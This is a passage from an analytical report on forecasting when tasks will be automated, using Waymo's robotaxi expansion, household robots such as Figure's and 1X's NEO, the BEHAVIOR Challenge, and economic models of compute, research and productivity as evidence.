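Any taxi company would be familiar with the issues in the last four rows. For example, Waymo can't pick up passengers at Los Angeles International Airport, partly because the airport wants to finish a much-delayed train first. Drivers in San Diego County complain that Waymo's cars take up public charging points. Waymo has also raised $5 billion in debt to expand the service.

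The shared costs in the break-even inequality explain why the company wants to grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that its engineering costs $1 billion a year and each car saves $90,000 a year in drivers' pay, roughly two full-time wages. With 4,488 cars, engineering costs about $223,000 per car, far more than the saving. With 20,000 cars, it costs $50,000 per car, which leaves $40,000 a year for the vehicle, electricity, cleaning and remote staff.

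It is harder to say whether the rare events still need research. For most of 2026, Waymo has been trying to fix its cars' problem with freeway construction zones. It stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and resumed the rides at the end of July. After the new incidents in November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway rides in other states too. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it issued the recall for closed lanes.

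Waymo's record with school buses is more encouraging. It finished updating its software in November 2025, but most of the violations that regulators are investigating happened afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If that lasts, the problem took several rounds of engineering but no new method. If Waymo's cars still enter closed lanes after the next remedy, a forecaster should start to treat freeway driving as at least partly dependent on long research, and city driving still as a question of cost.

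### Whether each new city needs less work

If driving has mostly become an installation problem, each new city should be cheaper and quicker to open than the last. Waymo's opening dates suggest that this is happening. It opened in San Francisco two years after Phoenix, and in Los Angeles two years after that. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

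Waymo could have kept the same schedule by hiring more people, even if each city took as much work as before. It hasn't published the staff time or test miles that each city requires. It still runs closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads before opening, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

New services are also much smaller than mature ones. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures showing more than 1,200 cars covering over 330 square miles around San Francisco, but only dozens of cars covering 50 or 60 square miles in each of the three cities where service opened in September. It may now be easy to open in a small, carefully chosen area but still slow to cover a whole city.

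Tesla is betting that it can avoid much of the local work by using end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to turn camera images directly into driving commands. In *Cybercab Scale-up*, the roboticist Paxton (2026) sees some evidence that this approach will let Tesla expand faster than Waymo. Tesla's driver-assistance software already works in many countries, and the British company Wayve, which takes a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. But supervised drives are demonstrations, with all the weaknesses of the ones in 2010, and Tesla's driverless service covers only a few cities.

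The best evidence would be the number of months and test miles between a company's first drive in a city and its first driverless ride there, along with how often its cars need remote help in the first few months. If these figures fall from city to city for areas of the same size, the work is becoming routine. Without them, the faster openings are encouraging but not proof.

### How driving bears on the two arguments

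Much of the low-hanging-fruit argument rests on the example of driving. Driving was much harder for machines than for people, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, and automating it was slow despite the huge wage bill for drivers and the billions of dollars spent. A forecaster who saw a car drive itself down a Californian road in 2010 and classed driving as cheaply automatable would have been wrong by at least a decade.

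The argument's conclusion fits driving less well, because progress sped up towards the end. Waymo took 15 years to reach 50,000 rides a week and less than two more to reach 500,000. Tools also improved, with advances such as deep learning and cheaper sensors, so the task's difficulty in 2004 was a poor guide to its difficulty in 2020. And companies started working on self-driving cars long before they had automated many easier tasks, because success would be so valuable.

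The backlog reply was wrong about driving for most of this history because there were no easy methods left untried. It may be right about the next few years, if expanding automated city driving now depends mainly on cars, depots and permits. In that case, automated driving could spread to many more places without another breakthrough.

At its third-quarter rate, Waymo would drive about 133 million miles a year in California, whereas Americans drove nearly three trillion miles a year in the mid-2010s. Even if driving in other cities doubled Waymo's mileage, it would be about 0.01% of the country's total. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting when machines will learn to drive, which could be dated to 2020, or when they will replace drivers, which they have barely started to do.

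Driving is also an unusual task to automate. Roads have standard markings and written rules. With a person at the wheel, a developer can collect data for years on the same roads and in the same traffic that the finished system will face. One system can serve millions of customers, which justifies more spending than a rarer task would. These advantages suggest that many other research-bound tasks will take longer to automate. On the other hand, few other tasks can kill a bystander in a second, so systems for many of them could go into use with far more errors than a car is allowed.

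People also discuss driving because it was famously hard to automate and the effort then succeeded, so it isn't a random draw from the tasks that looked hard in 2004. To estimate how long such tasks usually take to automate, we would need a list made at the time, including those that researchers later abandoned and those that nobody funded.

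## Domestic work as a test case

Machines took over some household chores long before anyone built a self-driving car, but people in the UK aged 15 to 64 still spend about 43% of all their work and study time on unpaid domestic work, according to *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

### What appliances automated and what they left

A washing machine turns clothes in a drum with water and detergent, so unlike a person washing a shirt by hand, it doesn't have to find a stain or tell a sleeve from a collar. A dishwasher similarly sprays everything in its racks. Both work because a person first does the irregular part, which is picking things out of a heap, deciding what can go together and putting each item where the machine can reach it. Afterwards, the person takes everything out, folds the clothes and puts it all away.

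Washing machines automated the washing but left people to do most of the work of collecting dirty clothes from the bedroom, folding them and returning them. Washing needed only motors, pumps and timers. Automating the other tasks also required a machine that could find and handle soft objects in a cluttered room, and nobody knew how to build one.

British households spent far less time on cooking, cleaning and laundry in the 2000s than in the 1920s. Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute the change partly to appliances and partly to changing habits. Dishwashers were less common in Japan, where 25% of households owned one in 2014, than in the UK, where 41% did in 2011. They work equally well in both countries, so a lack of research doesn't explain the gap. Japan's smaller homes and lower pay for women may explain it. Japanese women with higher incomes are more likely to have a dishwasher, but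 men's incomes make no such difference.

It is harder to say why people still do the loading, sorting and folding. These chores could be research-bound or merely unprofitable to automate.

### What 65 experts expected

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan a version of this question between September 2020 and June 2021. They had identified 285 people in universities, corporate research and business, and tried to find similar numbers of women and men. They interviewed ten of the experts to finalize the survey questions, then ran two rounds of the survey online.

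The survey divided domestic work into 17 tasks, and experts estimated what percentage of the time spent on each could be automated in five and ten years. After the first round, the experts who gave the highest and lowest estimates explained their reasons. Everyone then saw the explanations and the summary results, without names, and could revise their estimates. All but eight did, and the estimates moved somewhat closer together.

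The average was 27% in five years and 39% in ten. *The future(s) of unpaid work* gives these averages for each task:

| Task | Automatable in 5 years | Automatable in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Dishwashing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
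| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Escorting a child outside the home | 14% | 24% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

The experts broadly agreed on how the tasks ranked but disagreed on how much of the time spent on them could be automated. Averaged over all the tasks, one expected 9% of the time to be automatable in ten years, and another expected 72%.

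British experts gave a ten-year average of 42%, and Japanese experts 36%. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK (46% against 38%) but slightly less optimistic in Japan (35% against 38%). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert jobs have little experience of housework. Some of these men said there would be little demand for such expensive machines, but one Japanese woman pointed out that people already pay high prices for good vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. Experts in research and development, who may know the practical problems best, were the most cautious professional group, averaging 35%.

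The survey told the experts to consider only what would be technically feasible, but many couldn't or wouldn't. Most of their explanations for the low care-work figures concerned privacy, whether people would accept a machine looking after a child, and how it would affect the child's development. The 21% for physical childcare therefore reflects people's preferences as well as technical difficulty, so a forecaster can't conclude from it alone that the task needs long research. The washing machine fits the view of another expert, who thought that most manual tasks could be automated if someone designed the right surroundings for them, and that cost was the real obstacle.

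The 65 experts were not a random sample, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that differences in characteristics such as age could explain some of the gaps between groups. The overall averages also give every task equal weight, however many hours people spend on it. The five-year forecasts reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026, so we can now compare them with real machines.

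### Figure's trial in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published results for a control system called Helix 2.5. The company had rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds there. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules for a success:

- **Tidying:** put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute for each.
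- **Towels:** fold each one so that its corners meet to within about an inch, in at most three minutes.
- **Beds:** get the pillows and both top corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet, with a minute for each pillow and each side.

Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Partly finished jobs counted as failures, as did runs in which a person stepped in for safety. An otherwise identical system without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of videos of human behaviour, completed about 9%.

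The homes, furniture, toys and towels were all new to the robots, but Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The previous version, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher but relied on data from the rooms it would work in. Coping with an unfamiliar home is therefore real progress, though the trial doesn't show that the robots can learn an unfamiliar chore.

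Figure chose the tasks, ran the trial and scored it, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* also points out that a household robot would have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

A robot that completes a long job 56% of the time can still be good at each step. If it has to pick up 15 toys and its mistakes are independent, it completes 56% of runs when it handles each toy correctly 96.2% of the time. To complete 95% of runs, it would have to handle each toy correctly 99.7% of the time, which means making about one-eleventh as many mistakes. Figure's robots may be close to useful, in that each action usually works, and still need a lot of improvement.

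### What 1X's NEO does alone

Figure doesn't sell its robot to households, but the American company 1X takes orders for one called NEO. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit. 1X started full production in California on 30 April 2026, according to Dr. Web's *1X NEO Humanoid* (2026). On its order page, 1X promises the first American deliveries in 2026 and deliveries to other countries from 2027. Market Business News cautions that these plans don't show that many households have the robot.

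NEO can do only simple things alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example and says any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. For other chores, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operates the robot remotely. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first. In late October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as operator-controlled.

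In an early test for journalists, 1X's NEO robot was slow even with operators controlling it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. 1X has since given NEO new hands with a sense of touch. Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable control software before it can do everyday chores.

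A chore isn't automated if a person steers the robot through it. These remote-controlled sessions are useful to 1X mainly because they produce training data. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects NEO to do most tasks alone later in 2026 but admits that the quality won't be great at first, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

On this evidence, the experts' forecast that 31% of ironing and folding time would be automatable within five years looks too optimistic. If a prototype counts, Figure's towel folding might meet the forecast a few months late. But the survey also asked what a household would pay for a year's use of the automation, which suggests that the forecast meant a product people can buy, and no robot on sale comes close to automating that much of the work.

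### Results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in which outside teams control a simulated two-armed robot on wheels. The 2026 edition has 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven virtual houses. For each task, the teams get 200 recordings of people operating the same robot to do it. The robot then has 1.5 times those people's average time to finish the task.

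The organisers test the leading entries on arrangements that the teams have not seen. The ranking uses a Q-score, which BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The best results on the hidden tests, as reported by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, were:

| Entry | Number of tasks | Q-score | Whole tasks completed |
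|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 second place | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |

The sets of tasks differed between the two years, but He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, also tested their system on the original 50. It completed 38.1% of them in their own tests, about three times the 2025 winner's rate, with a shorter time limit. The demonstrations for those tasks were the same in both years, so the improvement must have come from better models and training, including training on other data.

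The Q-score is higher than the completion rate because robots often do most of a chore without finishing it. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that its own system successfully disposed of batteries in nine of ten runs. The system had a Q-score of 0.85 for collecting aluminium cans but finished the job only three times, and it never finished sorting vegetables, despite a Q-score of 0.51.

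Unreliability seems to be a larger problem than inability. The researchers reviewed all their evaluations and took the best result that any version of their system had achieved for each arrangement of each task. By this measure, the system completed 79.5%, about twice its normal rate. This is an upper limit on what they could achieve by choosing the right version each time, because the best of many attempts includes lucky ones.

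People had completed all 100 tasks through the robot's own arms and cameras, so by the teleoperation test its body is good enough for them. But this was shown only in simulation, which models friction and contact imperfectly, and seven houses are too few to show how a robot would cope with a new home.

### A method that works but costs too much

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of an unprofitable method. The entry it describes came ninth and used an ordinary trained robot controller for most tasks. For 14 tasks that the controller did badly, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra ran the robot instead. Astra practised each task in the simulator, wrote notes for itself and then controlled the robot through short programs. Its average Q-score on those tasks was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for the controller.

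A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. A cleaner paid $30 an hour would charge about $3 for a six-minute chore. Astra's method is therefore unprofitable for now, but it could become affordable without new robotics research if AI models get much cheaper.

The comparison favours Astra. Larchenko and colleagues gave it tasks where it had done better in their trials or where the controller had scored almost nothing. The simulation also paused while Astra computed its next action, but a real pan would keep heating. In an earlier arrangement, Astra took over only when the controller got stuck, and together they scored zero on all eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors. Tasks that require such precise fitting are better candidates for the class that needs long research.

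### What a $20,000 robot would have to save

A household can apply the break-even inequality by treating its unpaid hours as the labour saved. The price of the robot already includes the buyer's share of the development costs. The yearly saving is

S = vH [p − s − (1 − p) f]

Here v is the value of an hour of the household's time, and H is the hours of chores it gives the robot each year, measured by how long a person would take. The robot succeeds at a share p of the chores. Someone spends s hours supervising for each hour of chores, and clearing up after a failure takes a fraction f of the time the chore would have taken.

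Suppose the following, for illustration:

- The robot costs $20,000 and lasts five years, with $1,000 a year for electricity and repairs, or $5,000 a year in total.
- The household gives it ten hours of chores a week, or 520 hours a year.
- It values its time at $20 an hour.
- Clearing up after a failure takes a quarter as long as the chore itself.

The household's yearly gain or loss is then:

| Success rate | No supervision | 15 minutes per hour of chores | 30 minutes per hour of chores |
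|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | −$320 | −$2,920 | −$5,520 |
| 80% | +$2,800 | +$200 | −$2,400 |
| 95% | +$4,750 | +$2,150 | −$450 |

At Figure's success rate, the robot loses money even if nobody watches it. At 80%, it makes money only if it needs little supervision. Cutting supervision from 30 minutes to 15 is worth $2,600 a year, more than raising the success rate from 80% to 95%. In practice, a higher success rate also reduces supervision, because people watch a robot when they expect it to fail.

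A slow robot isn't a problem if it can fold towels while everyone is out. But if it takes three minutes to fold a towel that a person could fold in 20 seconds, supervising it the whole time would take nine times as long as folding the towel by hand.

The table is too strict for chores where a half-finished job still helps. A robot that leaves one of 15 toys on the floor has done most of the tidying, but Figure would count the run as a failure.

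The other assumptions matter just as much. If the household values its time at $10 an hour, even a perfect robot that needs no supervision saves only $200 a year more than it costs. Some hours, such as those people enjoy spending on cooking or gardening, shouldn't count at all. The dishwasher figures from Japan suggest that the value a household puts on an hour depends partly on whose hour it is.

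The number of chores the robot can do also limits the saving. At $20 an hour, a perfect robot must do nearly five hours of work a week to pay for itself. A small household may not have that much towel folding, bed making and tidying, so a robot that does only those chores could be unprofitable however well it works. Each additional chore it could do would increase the saving, as with the general-purpose robots that could take over rare laboratory procedures.

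NEO does so little without its operators that it would fail the test today. Using operators shifts the labour instead of removing it. If folding a garment takes an operator two minutes and the owner 20 seconds, 1X has to pay for six hours of work to save the owner one hour.

### How homes differ from roads

Homes are less standardised than roads, because every kitchen has its own layout and people keep moving things around. A home robot also faces a harder physical problem than a self-driving car, which avoids touching anything but the road. The robot has to touch almost everything it works on, and a wine glass, a wet towel and a stiff drawer each need a different amount of force.

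But many failures at home do much less harm than failures on the road. A badly folded towel harms nobody, and the robot can usually stop and wait for help. This makes ordinary reliability far quicker to measure than the safety of a car. By the 3/n formula, showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 300 attempts without a failure. Ten robots each doing five chores a day could finish these in six days. Measuring the rate of failures that could injure someone, such as dropping a hot pan or falling on a child, would still require a much longer record.

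Training data is also harder to collect for home robots than for self-driving cars. Developers could fit cameras to cars that people were already driving, but nobody was already doing housework by operating a robot. This is one reason for the robot data gap.

Companies are now paying to make up for the lack of data from homes. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure planned to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film their chores. Figure has said that Index, its collection of video, grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, which would come to 2,100 years of video a year. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also describes a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. 1X is trying to create a fleet by selling robots before they can do much alone, so its remote operators have a similar role to the safety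 drivers in early self-driving cars.

### Evidence for each argument

The history of appliances fits the low-hanging-fruit argument well. Machines took over the part of laundry that engineers could make regular, but decades later people still fold the clothes. In late 2026, the best systems fail about half the time at chores that most adults find easy, in simulation or in a company's own trial. Physical childcare came last in the experts' estimates, and Larchenko's team failed at precise fitting.

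Progress over the past year does not fit the argument's conclusion that progress will slow. Completion rates on the original BEHAVIOR tasks roughly tripled, and in Figure's trial, learning from human video raised success about sixfold on three different chores at once. The roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he set tests for humanoids, such as buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots passed the tests within months. Passing shows that robots can do such tasks, but not how often they would fail in someone's home.

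If the backlog reply is right, we should expect this kind of broad improvement, where one tool helps with many tasks. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* also supports the reply, since the company taught a system built for sorting parcels to fold towels by changing only the training data. But according to the same reply, many remaining tasks are easy or merely unprofitable to automate. Until recently, folding and tidying were neither, because they first required general-purpose robot learning, which took years of research.

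For folding, tidying and bed making, the remaining work may now be mostly data collection and engineering. The best way to find out is to track whether Figure's failure rate plateaus, as in the bakery example, while its video collection grows.

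## From sorted tasks to a forecast

The earlier tests suggest why people still do a task. To turn that into a forecast, the forecaster states a class, a level of confidence and then a date. In late 2026, four tasks might come out like this:

| Task and quality bar | Current systems | Cost | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering emailed invoices, with no more errors than a clerk | Existing software meets the bar for ordinary invoices | Pays for a firm with hundreds of invoices | Cheaply automatable | 90% |
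| Inspecting ingredients at one bakery that buys its own system | Known vision methods probably meet the bar | At least 11 times the wages saved | Unprofitable | 75% |
| Driving a taxi on city streets, with remote help every 200 miles or so | Waymo does this in parts of 15 metropolitan areas | Probably pays with a larger fleet | Cheaply automatable | 65% |
| Folding towels in an unfamiliar home, with 95% success and nobody watching | Figure's robots completed 56% of attempts at three chores | Towels alone would not pay for a $20,000 robot | Research-bound | 55% |

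The confidence figures are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. It helps to decide where the rest of the probability goes. For the bakery, most of the other 25% is the chance that a general-purpose AI model can already judge the ingredients from photographs, which would make the task cheap to automate. For the taxi, the rest is mainly the chance that the service will keep costing more than human drivers. For the towels, suppose the forecaster gives 10% to "cheaply automatable" and 35% to "unprofitable", in case more data makes the robot reliable but it does too few chores to pay for itself.

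These classes apply only to the tasks as described. A shared system for the bakery or freeway driving for the taxi could change them.

### Estimating the wait for research

One way to forecast a research-bound task is to look at how long similar tasks took to go from demonstration to everyday use. Driving took 15 years, from the first successful desert race in 2005 to Waymo's public driverless service in 2020. Figure's robots folded towels in unfamiliar homes in September 2026, so the same gap would put a useful towel-folding robot in 2041.

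A single date hides the uncertainty. If the average wait is 15 years and the chance of success is the same every year, the probability of success within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/15)

or 28% within five years and 49% within ten. The forecaster can then combine the classes. Suppose the chance of automating towel folding by the end of 2031 is 28% if the task is research-bound, 50% if it is unprofitable and 90% if it is cheaply automatable. The overall forecast is

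0.55 × 28% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.10 × 90% ≈ 42%

Someone who treated the task as certainly research-bound would have said 28%, so the doubt about its class matters a good deal.

A forecast like this also needs a clear test of success. In Epoch AI's article about automating its author's job, for example, one task is to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website. The author gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028, and would count it as done only if the result was good enough to use in practice.

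Past gaps can mislead in several ways. An average of completed gaps is too short because it leaves out tasks that researchers gave up on. The starting date is also partly arbitrary. Counting from Google's road tests in 2010 instead of the desert race would shorten the gap for driving to ten years. Towel folding may need less time than driving because mistakes aren't dangerous. If nobody has demonstrated a task yet, the gap covers only the wait after the first demonstration, which can come with little warning, as it did in computer vision.

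### Models that link tasks to computing

Another approach is to estimate how much computing a task requires and when AI developers will have it. Economists who do this usually measure *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

years = log(compute needed / compute now) / log g

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* put annual growth in AI's experimental computing and software efficiency at three- to fourfold each. If effective compute grew at the product of those rates, nine- to sixteenfold a year, a task that needed 1,000 times today's amount would be about three years away. If the task needed 1,000 times more compute than estimated, it would be about six years away.

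*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of automation and economic growth, ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by the effective compute needed to train a system that can do them. As developers train larger systems, the share of tasks that AI can do rises. A system can also do somewhat harder tasks than its training allows if it uses more computing each time it runs:

running cost = minimum cost × (compute needed / largest training run)ᵐ

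This penalty applies when a task needs more training compute than the largest training run so far has used, and m sets how quickly the penalty grows. If m is 1, a task that needs ten times the compute of the largest training run takes ten times the minimum compute to run. Beyond a certain limit, extra running time no longer helps.

These ranges resemble the three classes. AI can do some tasks at the minimum cost, some only at a higher cost that may exceed a worker's wage, and some not at all. But in GATE, enough computing eventually lets AI do the tasks in the last group, whereas a research-bound task may need something other than computing, such as a robot hand with a good sense of touch.

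Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out the supply and quality of data and doesn't distinguish manual from mental tasks. Processing invoices and folding towels therefore sit on the same scale, and the forecaster has to decide how far apart to place them. That decision depends on judgements about data, dexterity and feedback that the model leaves out.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a similar ranking to study wages and output up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity, and the threshold rises exponentially. Their tasks are much smaller than O*NET's. For example, they split "Teach theories of economics" into planning a lecture, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and so on. Tom Davidson's 2023 model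 of a possible take-off in economic growth, which they cite, also belongs to this group.

What happens next depends on how many very complex tasks there are. Suppose the share of tasks above a threshold I is I^(−k), a pattern with a few tasks of almost unlimited complexity. If I grows as e^(gt), the share left after t years is

(e^(gt))^(−k) = e^(−kgt)

so machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year and never finish. If there is instead a most complex task, automation reaches 100% on a definite date. Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixed case, in which AI quickly automates a large group of tasks and a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once the economy has built up enough capital for labour to be scarce again.

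Their model can't predict when full automation will arrive. Full automation takes 20 years in one of their four scenarios and five in another, but they chose those periods to match a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The simulations show what would follow if he were right, so a forecaster who cites them as independent support for either timeline is counting his opinion twice.

### How research uses up easy ideas

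Models based on computing treat research as steady progress along one line. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, instead separate easy ideas from hard ones. They compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach them all but works more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

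λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that AI agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples still on the tree.

Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the possible improvements, and that r is 0.5 per million dollars for agents and 0.1 for people. The shares left undiscovered are then:

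| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| $10 million | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| $30 million | 40% | 5% | 4% |

Agents make much faster progress at first, but stop at 40% however much the firm spends on them. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first $3.6 million on agents and everything after that on people.

Suppose the firm has spent $10 million on the best mix and 26% of the improvements remain undiscovered. If a new model can reach 80% of the tree instead of 60%, the firm could cut the undiscovered share to about 11%, after which progress would slow again. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect a jump with each generation of models, although frequent releases would make overall progress look smoother.

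In this model, the low-hanging-fruit argument holds between generations of AI models, and something like the backlog reply holds just after a new generation arrives. This model also explains why a quick run of successes is weak evidence about the hard ideas. On Cunningham and Shetty's loose reading of the evidence, by March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the agent twice would not double the gain, because the first run would already have found most of the improvements it could find.

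The sharp limit on what agents can reach is a simplification. Cunningham and Shetty assume that a discovery by people doesn't open up new ones for agents, though they think it does in practice. They also leave out the help AI gives human researchers. Both effects would make progress smoother and could keep agents useful for longer.

### The low-hanging-fruit argument in numbers

The same reasoning works for a whole list of tasks. Suppose people still do 100 tasks. Firms automate 20% of the remaining easy tasks each year and 2% of the remaining hard ones, and the list starts with 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones:

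| Point in time | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Tasks automated in the next year | Share of remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 12.8 | 12.8% |
| After 5 years | 19.7 | 36.2 | 4.7 | 8.3% |
| After 10 years | 6.4 | 32.7 | 1.9 | 5.0% |
| After 10 years, with a new method | 21.4 | 17.7 | 4.6 | 11.9% |

In the first ten years, the pace falls from 12.8% to 5% only because most of the easy tasks have already been automated. No task gets harder, and firms never get worse at automating either kind. This is the most convincing form of the low-hanging-fruit argument because it doesn't require research to stall.

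In the last row, a new method moves 15 tasks from the hard group to the easy one, and the pace returns to about 12%. General-purpose robot learning might be such a method for household chores. Even at that pace, firms would automate fewer than five tasks in the following year, compared with almost 13 at the start. Five years later, the pace would have fallen to 7.5%, so only a series of new methods could keep it near 12%.

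The size of the recovery depends on how general the method is. Moving 15 tasks means making nearly half of the remaining hard tasks easy at once. A method that moved only five would raise the pace to about 7%.

Sorting mistakes matter even more over a long period. If the list had contained 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones, 60 tasks would be left after ten years instead of 39. A forecaster should therefore run the calculation with several plausible mixes. Weighting the tasks by working hours also helps when the forecast is about employment.

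### From automated tasks to productivity

Acemoglu used a calculation of this kind to estimate how much AI would add to productivity. It relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu measures the share of tasks that AI affects by their value in the economy. If AI affects 4.6% of tasks and cuts their cost by 14.4%, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by 0.66%, his upper estimate for ten years. According to official figures that Epoch AI cites, US total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year between 1988 and 2022, so AI would add less than a tenth to the usual annual rate.

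Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because early evidence about AI comes from easy-to-learn tasks. If 73% of the affected tasks are easy and the gains on the others are a quarter as large, the result is

0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53%

The obvious objection is that his inputs are out of date, because the studies available to him in 2024 measured earlier systems and AI agents now do work that those systems could not. If the share of tasks and the average saving had both doubled since then, the gain would be four times as large, or about 2.6%. The share is especially uncertain because he assumed that automation would be profitable for only 23% of exposed tasks, Svanberg and colleagues' figure for firms that each build their own vision system. Using their 88% figure for shared systems instead would raise the estimate to about 2.5% even without better AI.

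Acemoglu would probably reply that better test results don't change either input by themselves. Firms still have to adopt the systems and save money after paying for installation and checking, and the recent successes may again be mostly in easy tasks. He could also point out that critics can use different numbers in his formula. Assuming that AI affects 40% of tasks and cuts their cost by a quarter would give a 10% gain, but a critic would have to defend both figures.

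His reply is reasonable for the next few years, when most firms will still be fitting AI into existing work. It is weaker for a ten-year forecast, as Erdil's objection about new abilities implies. Hulten's theorem is also most reliable for small changes, so a forecaster who expects AI to transform much of the economy needs a model of how tasks depend on each other.

### When the remaining tasks are bottlenecks

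If tasks depend on each other, counting them can be very misleading. GATE combines tasks with a formula in which plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. With one plausible setting, total labour input is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task. Suppose that machines increase the amount of every automated task a thousandfold. Total labour input then rises by these factors:

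| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers leave work | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 20 | 290 |

If displaced workers leave, automating the first 60 tasks out of 100 raises the total to only 2.5 times its original level. Automating another 20 doubles that to 5 times. The remaining tasks limit the total, so having more people do them would help a great deal. *GATE* treats the two columns as extremes because, in practice, some workers would retrain and others would not.

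The remaining tasks may not be important, though. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work grows too or each extra unit becomes enormously valuable. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and science as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth, and his examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

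Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any work with enough computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. If people kept doing a bottleneck task, its output would fall further and further behind the rest, so adding computing to it would eventually become worthwhile. In the long run, therefore, computers do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it would use computing that is more valuable elsewhere. Having 30 tasks left for people could severely limit growth in an economy where those tasks are bottlenecks, and make almost no difference in one where they are supplementary.

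Restrepo's account of the transition fits the classes used here. If algorithms are the constraint, as with research-bound tasks, firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how, and wages can change suddenly. If computing is the constraint, as with unprofitable tasks, a method exists but isn't worth using until computing is cheaper, and wages change gradually. But Restrepo assumes that every task becomes feasible, so his model can't help a forecaster decide whether a particular task will.

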